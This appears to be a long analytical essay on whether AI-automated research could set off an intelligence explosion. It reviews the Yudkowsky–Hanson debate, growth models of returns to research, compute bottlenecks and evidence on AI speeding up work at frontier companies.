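François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and so can't be increased simply by improving the brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and a child who grows up without human contact does not acquire most of the abilities we call intelligent. Most of what people can do comes from language, tools and knowledge that others left them. On this view, an AI that rewrites its own code improves one part of a much larger system, and the other parts soon limit the gains. Chollet added that science already improves itself recursively, yet makes roughly steady progress despite enormous growth in the number of scientists.

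Chollet's objection is strong against the lone program in a basement that Yudkowsky sometimes imagined, but weaker against the general idea. Ability depends on the brain as well as its surroundings. Yudkowsky had remarked in 2008 that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, and growing up among people does not change that. Chollet's argument also doesn't show that the limit is anywhere near human ability. An AI that has absorbed much of what people have written, and can run experiments on a company's computers, already has rich surroundings. Science has also had to rely on the same human brains so far, which was Yudkowsky's point about the missing loop.

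### Which predictions held up?

The two sides made enough side predictions for a rough comparison with AI as it developed.

| Subject | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, Lenat's later project to enter common-sense facts by hand | A dead end | A promising start | Leading models make no use of it |
| First route to machine intelligence | AI programs | Emulations of scanned brains, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
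| Compute | Much less important than algorithms | Very important | Frontier models need huge amounts |
| Sharing between projects | Difficult | Easier as designs converge | Most projects use similar neural networks, and methods spread |
| Human knowledge | A good design could largely do without it | Essential | Models train on vast amounts of human writing |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight overall lead, mainly for his views on compute and sharing. Yudkowsky had suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or even a 1996 one, and nobody has come close to building such a mind. But algorithms have also mattered a great deal, as the 700-fold saving since GPT-2 shows. Several readers disputed the verdict on sharing in the comments, objecting that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and cannot easily move knowledge directly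 from one to another. However, developers can train a model on another's outputs, which spreads abilities between companies even if the models differ internally.

In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human Go players without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as a victory in the dispute over whether AI needs human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without it. Language models, which became far more general, depend heavily on human knowledge. Yudkowsky did better on generality. He had argued that an AI able to do one demanding human job could learn many, whereas he took Hanson to expect a large population of specialists. A single frontier model now writes code, proves theorems and drafts letters. Hanson's belief in brain emulation has aged badly enough that, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, alignment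 researcher Paul Christiano is now the leading advocate of gradual progress.

The most telling test of Yudkowsky's argument comes from his own predictions. In December 2008 he thought it unlikely but possible that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it did little to improve itself. He said this would count against him to some degree, and it is roughly what happened. He was more confident that they could not then push it past the level of a very clever person without an intelligence explosion. That prediction is unresolved but looks weaker, because by 2026 models outperformed experts at some tasks and helped with AI research, yet no system had leapt from obscurity to dominance. In the 2013 explosion scenario, the AI solves protein structure prediction only after its first burst of self-improvement. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that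 did not improve itself in this way, largely solved the problem in 2020.

This record is a reason to discount his confidence that the gap between flat and explosive growth is narrow. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes a longer pattern of dramatic and seemingly overconfident beliefs about technology. The record is a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked the hope of building AI without understanding it, by hitting the problem with "a really big rock", and warned that anyone who succeeded could not predict a good outcome. Developers did succeed that way, with large neural networks whose workings they only partly understand. He was wrong to dismiss the method, but his warning applies to the systems it produced.

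Hanson's picture of several rivals improving together fits the industry well so far, but it depends on the rivals continuing to learn from one another. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers and used it to build the next would be following the UberTool plan, with a tool that could do some of the inventing. Whether the company could get far ahead of its rivals would depend on how much of the work the model could take over, and on whether each improvement made the next one easier or harder to find.

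## When would the loop speed up, and when would it fade?

Economists have long studied whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Researchers build on earlier discoveries, but they also tend to make the easy discoveries first. In 1995 Charles Jones put both effects into one equation in a model of how research drives economic growth. Most attempts to predict the course of recursive self-improvement now start from that equation, including those by Cunningham and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues.

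### The growth model for ordinary research

In the version for AI, algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

where *L* is the amount of research labour, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and ^ means "to the power of". People usually measure progress in percentages or doubling times, so it helps to divide this rate by *A*. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β. More labour raises it, and the efficiency already achieved holds it back.

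The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, a company would need four times the staff to double its rate of progress.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that β is 1 and the size of the team never changes. If the team raises efficiency from 1 to 2 in the first year, it will reach 3 in the second year and 4 in the third. Growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. With λ at 1, the team would have to double every year to keep growth at 100%. Something like this has happened in most fields. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

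### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If they find a way to run themselves with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many of them. *L* therefore grows in proportion to *A*, and *A* can take its place in the formula:

growth rate ∝ *A*^λ ÷ *A*^β = *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows, and if the two are equal, it continues at a steady percentage rate. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates exactly when *r* is above 1.

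The step from *A* to *L* is safest for improvements that make AI cheaper to run. Many improvements instead make AI cheaper to train, which gives a company better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Better researchers may be worth more than the formula allows, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may never match one genius. But nobody knows how much extra research a somewhat cleverer system would produce.

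The simplest case is λ = 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the number of AI researchers also doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. This factor is about 0.79 for *r* = 1.5 and about 1.35 for *r* = 0.7. The first doubling in the table takes a month, a figure taken from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

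| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Days taken if *r* = 0.7 | Days taken if *r* = 1 | Days taken if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 4 times | 41 | 30 | 24 |
| Third | 8 times | 55 | 30 | 19 |
| Fourth | 16 times | 74 | 30 | 15 |
| Fifth | 32 times | 100 | 30 | 12 |
| All five | 32 times | About 300 | About 150 | About 100 |

The speeding-up and fading cases differ less at first than they do later. Even with *r* at 0.7, efficiency improves 32-fold in ten months. Forethought very roughly estimates that this may be similar to the yearly gains of today's best systems, which also benefit from more chips and more spending. After that, five more doublings would take about a month if *r* were 1.5, but more than three and a half years if it were 0.7.

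### Estimating r from history

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation, using evidence from human research. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research labour must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of the work, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. If research labour doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2.

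In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published each year as a stand-in for research labour, and compared it with estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest, but the uncertainty was large. The 90% range was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the language model range lies entirely above 1.

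The data behind these numbers are poor. For software progress, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate in each subfield, so they had to assume steady progress. Counting papers by subfield also misses ideas that spread from one subfield to another. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, a technique that owes a great deal to computer vision. Adding all computer vision papers to the count would not solve the problem, since many have nothing to do with language.

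Ho and Whitfill also measured research input using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. Weighted by their shares of the cost, combined input grew roughly 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency grew about threefold. This implies that *r* was slightly below 1. But OpenAI also relies on outside research, which probably grew more slowly than the company did, so the true value may be higher.

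*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) bases another estimate mainly on the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance. This measure is closer to what determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. The central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

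These results weakly suggest a value above 1. They don't settle how far progress depends on compute for experiments. One simple adjustment for a fixed supply of chips brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used estimates from paper counts to calculate how fast progress would be after full automation. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4 and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.39. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after efficiency doubles about 8.5 times.

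They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of software progress, and rounded up to nine doublings. The total is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

or about a year and a half. Efficiency would by then have risen about 500-fold, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This holds only if *r* stays at the same level and no other limit appears.

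The weakest input is probably λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although adding researchers normally brings less than proportional gains. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number separately. But the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β affects how quickly it accelerates. If *r* stays at about 1.4 and λ is 1, the 17 months become about 23.

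The answer is also sensitive to *r*. With λ at 1 and the same first doubling, progress would become ten times as fast in a little over 14 months if *r* were 1.9, and in about three years if it were 1.2. At 1.1 it would take five and a half years, and efficiency would first have to improve about a hundred-billion-fold. Something else would almost certainly stop the acceleration before then, so a value just above 1 might make little practical difference.

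Starting from the slower long-run trend in language models, a factor of about 2.5 each year or a doubling every nine months, would double all of these times. But the calculation leaves out any jump in speed when full automation arrives, and that jump could be large. Leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models.

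A jump of that size would be far outside the conditions in which economists have tested the model, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so infinite labour gives infinite progress immediately. In reality, some discoveries have to wait for others, and even a very clever researcher has to wait for an experiment to finish. I would therefore treat the year and a half as an illustration of compounding, not a forecast.

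### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

Compute is the most disputed limit on self-improvement, but AI research also needs data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human demonstrations may not help much once models outperform the people giving them. Reinforcement learning has partly solved this problem in mathematics and coding, because models can learn from their own attempts.

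This method suits AI research fairly well because computers can check many of the results, but it suits biology less well because many answers come only from slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore keep an acceleration narrow. Forethought looked for data bottlenecks strong enough to prevent an acceleration, including a possible need for millions of recorded examples of every job, and was sceptical that any would. Its conclusion seems more plausible for AI research than for the rest of the economy.

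Tasks that are hard to automate also limit the speed-up, a problem computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. The gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much time the other parts take. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can help with 90 days of the work but not with the other 10. If AI makes its share ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, about five times as fast as before. If AI makes its share a hundred times as fast, the project still takes almost 11 days, and no further improvement in AI's speed can bring it below 10.

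The limit rises as AI learns to do more of the work. If only 5 of the original 100 days still needed people, the project could go up to 20 times as fast, and with 1 day it could go up to 100 times as fast. Progress can keep accelerating without full automation if the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. In Tadepalli's model, research is never fully automated, yet progress can accelerate indefinitely, but only if AI takes over new tasks and becomes more efficient at its existing ones, both fast enough. Rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

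Tadepalli estimated the speed of automation from the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Each doubling of that length appears to automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. In 200,000 simulations with inputs from plausible ranges, automation was fast enough in 85%, efficiency improved fast enough in 56%, and both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the last figure as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. It also treats longer tasks as harder, so a short task that is unusually difficult for AI, such as judging which surprising result to trust, could delay research longer than the model predicts.

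Some work takes time no matter how capable the researchers are. A large training run can last three months or more, but the fifth doubling in the table above takes only 12 days when *r* is 1.5. That schedule would be impossible if every improvement required training a new model from scratch.

Companies can reduce the delay from retraining by improving an existing model through post-training, or by using better algorithms to reach the same capability in a shorter run. But a shorter run means forgoing the more capable model that the same efficiency gain could have produced. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson concludes that retraining would delay an acceleration without preventing it. If training runs initially took 100 days, the explosion would take about three times as long as it would with no retraining, and would last more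 than ten months unless the other assumptions were very extreme. With 30-day runs, it would take about twice as long and last more than seven months.

### How an acceleration ends

Training time also affects what kind of acceleration is possible. Toby Ord of Oxford University, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the "generation time". Real improvements arrive in steps, although the growth model treats them as continuous, with each tiny gain in efficiency immediately helping to produce the next. The steps take very different amounts of time. An agent can redesign the software around a model in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades.

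In the continuous model, any *r* above 1 leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum. If every loop takes at least a week, for example, only about 52 loops can happen in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total at the end of the year is finite no matter how large the gains become. Efficiency can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many loops before that date.

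Progress can accelerate without any such shrinking. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the capability would be about 300 times as high after a year. Its growth would keep speeding up, but it would never become infinite. Ord thinks this kind of growth is considerably more likely than the kind that reaches infinity. A forecaster who sees rising growth rates might mistake it for the infinite kind.

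Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases, though the details depend on how much each loop adds. At first, people set the pace and progress is roughly exponential. As AI takes over more of the research, each loop takes less time and progress accelerates. Eventually some part of the loop can't go any faster, and progress settles into a new exponential, much steeper than the old one. As an invented example, if each loop doubles efficiency and the time per loop falls from a year to a month, growth rises from 2-fold to about 4,000-fold a year and then stops rising.

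The last phase begins when the system runs out of room to improve. Suppose that the best possible algorithms are about 1,000 times as efficient as the first fully automated researchers. Reaching them would take about ten doublings, or a little over four months if *r* stayed at 1.5. In practice, *r* would fall as the remaining improvements became scarce, so progress would slow before it stopped. The ceiling might come from the chips, the limits of neural networks or missing training data. Ord points out that an explosion could also stall well short of any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. It would not necessarily end with a system close to perfect intelligence.

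Even a measure that did reach infinity might not mean much. As a system's accuracy on a test approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes grows without limit. A graph of that time would shoot upwards while a graph of accuracy flattened out, and the system might still be poor at everything outside the test.

Ord concludes that an *r* above 1 over the past few years is evidence that progress could accelerate, but can't show that the acceleration will continue, because returns may change at levels of efficiency that nobody has reached. A value below 1 can't rule out a later acceleration either. Ord suggests also tracking how quickly the generation time is falling and how much further it could fall. He proposes that governments consider requiring frontier companies to report the generation time for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

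## Would progress then depend mainly on compute?

Jones's growth equation has terms for research labour and past progress, but none for the chips that researchers use in experiments. If AI systems did all the research, they would also need chips to run on. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic concludes that the availability of compute would then determine how fast AI develops. It adds that the speed of finding more efficient ways to train and run models might determine this instead. These predictions are quite different, because chip factories take years to build, while a company can adopt a better algorithm as soon as it finds one.

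### From salaries to chips

The reasoning behind Anthropic's claim has four steps:

1. Copies of a model replace human researchers. The amount of research labour then depends on how much inference compute a company has and how many copies it can run on it.
2. Researchers still have to test their ideas. Most tests involve training or running a model, which takes experimental compute.
3. The ideas that work go into a new model, which takes training compute.
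4. No remaining step has to wait for a person, so hiring more people would not speed anything up.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth assumes full automation, which hasn't happened yet. At Anthropic, so much AI-written code now needs checking that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

If all four steps held, a company could shift chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. With the same software and twice the chips, it could run twice as many of each and get about twice as much research done. So at any given moment, the pace of research would depend on compute. The disagreement is about what happens when the software improves but the number of chips stays the same.

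On a *chip-limited* view, progress can go only as fast as the supply of chips allows. That supply has been growing very quickly for the leading companies. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI notes that this growth comes partly from the leading companies taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they have most of those chips, their growth will depend on total chip production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

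On a *software-driven* view, better algorithms let the same chips run more and more AI researchers. A company with more chips would still go faster than one with fewer, but progress would accelerate even if the supply of chips were fixed, so limits on chips would do less to slow it.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Which view is right depends largely on how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. It then adds 900 equally able AI researchers, which run on separate chips, but gets no more chips for experiments. If every idea needs its own experiment and nobody can tell in advance which ideas are good, the lab still tests 100 ideas a month and the AI researchers add nothing. But if careful thought can replace some experiments, the lab could discard weak ideas early and design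 each experiment to answer several questions. It might then learn several times as much from the same chips.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. The table is based on their standard formula and the assumption that labour and experimental compute are equally important at the start. The lab's original output is set to 1.

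| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 100 times the researchers | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is below 1, the two are complements, and the lab reaches a ceiling however many researchers it adds. If it is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

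If the elasticity is above 1, progress on fixed chips accelerates whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. That seems unlikely, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have started an intelligence explosion.

At exactly 1, the answer depends on how much of research output comes from labour. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

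labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Ten times the labour then makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips, *r* would have to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Among the central estimates from historical data, only Ho and Whitfill's 1.9 for language models is above that, and only slightly. The exponents are a modelling choice, but they agree with a guess by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would roughly double the overall pace of research and development (METR 2026).

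### Evidence from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies buy. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more compute per employee. If a 1% rise in relative salaries goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

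Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database. Salaries came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

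Their simplest model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. In a second model, they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training run, so the experiments had to get larger as frontier models grew. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

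A hypothetical example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose that over several years salaries stay level, the price of compute halves, and a company's frontier training run grows eightfold. The company doubles its staff and uses eight times as much compute for research. Compute per employee has risen fourfold because its price halved, so the elasticity is 2.

If we instead count experiments at frontier scale, the company can run the same number as before, but each one costs four times as much because it needs eight times the compute at half the price. The staff has doubled, so the number of experiments per employee has halved. That is a much smaller change than the fourfold rise in price, and the elasticity is 0.5. By this measure, the company seems to keep paying for an input that got more expensive, whereas it seemed to be switching to a cheaper one when we counted compute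 itself.

Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs in their second model. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful, since the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts final training runs at only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

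The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line.

The answer depends partly on how large experiments have to be. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes him and adds that some ideas, such as training models to reason, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. This evidence favours the model of progress that includes frontier-scale experiments.

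However, researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment that uses a thousandth of a frontier run's compute predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute for one frontier run. Whitfill and Wu assume that the advantage from extrapolation stays fixed. If AI systems doing the research got steadily better at learning from small experiments, compute would be less of a bottleneck, even if each idea still needed an experiment.

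### More AI labour from the same chips

Even without any limit on experiments, the software-driven view depends on better software increasing the amount of AI labour, and some improvements don't do this. Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, which is how much useful work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

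Suppose a company's chips supply 1,000 hours of AI work a day, and its model can do half of all research tasks. If a new model can do every task but uses as much compute per hour of work, the chips still supply only 1,000 hours, now spread over twice as many tasks. If the new model instead does the same tasks with half the compute, the chips supply 2,000 hours, but people still have to do the remaining tasks, and their share of the work increasingly limits progress. This is why, in Tadepalli's model, both the range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency must improve quickly.

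Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for *r* puts efficiency barely above the level needed for an acceleration. Capability is much further above its threshold, because each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit set by human-only tasks about elevenfold, and twofold would be enough. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. So if the model is right, a shortage of AI labour on the available chips is more likely to stop an acceleration than a shortage of tasks that AI can do.

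This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that people would stop being the scarce input, but the result depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains, but in none of the fifth with the slowest. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a need for larger experiments or training runs would make acceleration harder than in these simulations.

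### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

Efficiency gains may depend on compute. An earlier study estimated that language model pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

The researchers started with a small transformer, removed or replaced one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from an older network design called an LSTM, predicted a 22-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only about eightfold. Adding estimates from other studies for better data and a few other techniques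 still left the total below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. Reaching a fairly easy target took an LSTM about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, but reaching a harder one took 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extending the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they could account for an efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold:

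- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7.
- All the other changes they included contributed a factor of 2.6.

The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings. A developer limited to very small training runs would have seen only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

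On this account, much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas was a few old ideas yielding larger gains as companies bought more chips. The measured rate of progress then depends on which model is used as the baseline. In one projection, successive transformers with a mixture-of-experts design gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, because their training runs keep growing. Relative to an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero. If training runs stopped growing, much of the apparent progress could stop too.

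This is the best case for the chip-limited view, but it relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ operations and the LSTM experiments fewer than 10¹⁷, whereas the 2023 comparison is at about 10²². The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and improvements in training data. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Developers now filter their data more carefully and generate examples aimed at particular skills. They can also train small models on the outputs of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early model made this way, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using 3% of the training compute. This method cannot advance the frontier by itself, because developers must first build a better large model.

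Davidson accepts that algorithms whose benefits grow with scale make an acceleration on fixed chips less likely, but thinks the effect is small. The LSTM comparison includes a decade of growth in compute, while AI companies probably compare each model with the one before it. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen a little over threefold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could also use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain on fixed compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson wants companies to publish real numbers of this kind.

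### Small training runs, large research budgets

In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan reported that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders had typically overestimated this figure. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many of the models used far less, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

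*My picture of the present in AI* calculates that 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months of training. The same chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a week. The calculation supported a guess that Claude Mythos used roughly 10²⁷. That guess could still be right because, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

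Kaplan's account fits other estimates of software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put models that had taken different tests onto a single scale of capability, then estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level was falling. The main estimate was about sixfold a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations could match one of 6 × 10²⁶ that used the previous year's methods. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. At those rates, efficiency gains would account for a little over half of the combined growth, measured in doublings, and for more if training compute grew more slowly.

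The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold across model families, and another method within the same framework gave twentyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models that reach a capability level an earlier model has already reached. Those models can learn from the leader's outputs and published methods, so this probably overstates how fast the leader could advance. Gundlach and colleagues could account for gains of only about 2.1-fold a year, though their figure covers an earlier period and fewer kinds of improvement.

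Anthropic's figures are strong evidence against the simplest chip-limited view, in which better models always need much larger training runs, but much weaker evidence about how much compute experiments need. The limit of 10²⁶ operations covers each model's training, including reinforcement learning, but not the research that came before it. Anthropic's total spending on compute grew about fourfold a year while it found these better algorithms. Some of that money went on serving customers, but Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

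Tadepalli makes a similar point about METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Rapid software progress may therefore have depended on growing research compute even though the final training runs stayed fairly small.

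### What would settle the question?

The evidence supports a weak form of the software-driven view. Anthropic could probably keep improving its models for some time if its supply of chips stopped growing, because recent gains have come mainly from better methods. It is much less clear whether that progress would accelerate, since the leading companies found those methods while their compute was growing several-fold a year. If it did accelerate, the need for large experiments seems the most likely reason the acceleration would fade. Epoch AI also expects strong compute bottlenecks, but gives a roughly 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a single year.

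A randomised trial inside an AI company could test this directly. The company would take similar research teams and randomly assign each to get only ten times the usual number of AI researchers, only ten times the usual budget for experiments, or both. After several months, an independent group would train models with each team's best methods, all at the same large scale, and measure how much compute the methods saved.

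The number of researchers would have to change a lot to reveal the elasticity. In the simple formula behind the table, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference that would be easy to miss. With ten times the researchers, output rises to 1.8 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.5 and to 4.3 times if it is 2. A company could hardly hire ten times as many people at short notice, but it can start more copies of a model whenever it has the chips to run them.

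A frontier company could also run a cheaper test of the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour by cutting some teams' experimental compute to a tenth. Their output would fall to about 18% of its usual level if the elasticity were 0.5, and to about 43% if it were 2. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity, but only a frontier company could run one near the scale of its largest models.

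Davidson's comparison at fixed training compute would complement such a trial by showing how much of each year's gain depends on larger training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, which could show whether research compute is growing alongside AI labour. Neither would show what happens when AI researchers outnumber today's staff by a thousand to one. The elasticity might be lower then, because the researchers would already have found most of the ways to avoid running experiments.

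## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, at least on tasks with clear right answers. Much of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. There are no randomised trials, so the best estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but most of the evidence behind it is secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published counts of the work their models do, polls of their staff and tests of research skill. These are easier to inspect, but they are weaker evidence of the overall pace of progress.

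### More code and more progress

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If anything, 80% is an undercount, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's code, and some of the remaining code wasn't typed by a person either. But the figure measures only who wrote the code, so lines count as Claude's even if an engineer specified the change in detail and corrected Claude's attempt three times.

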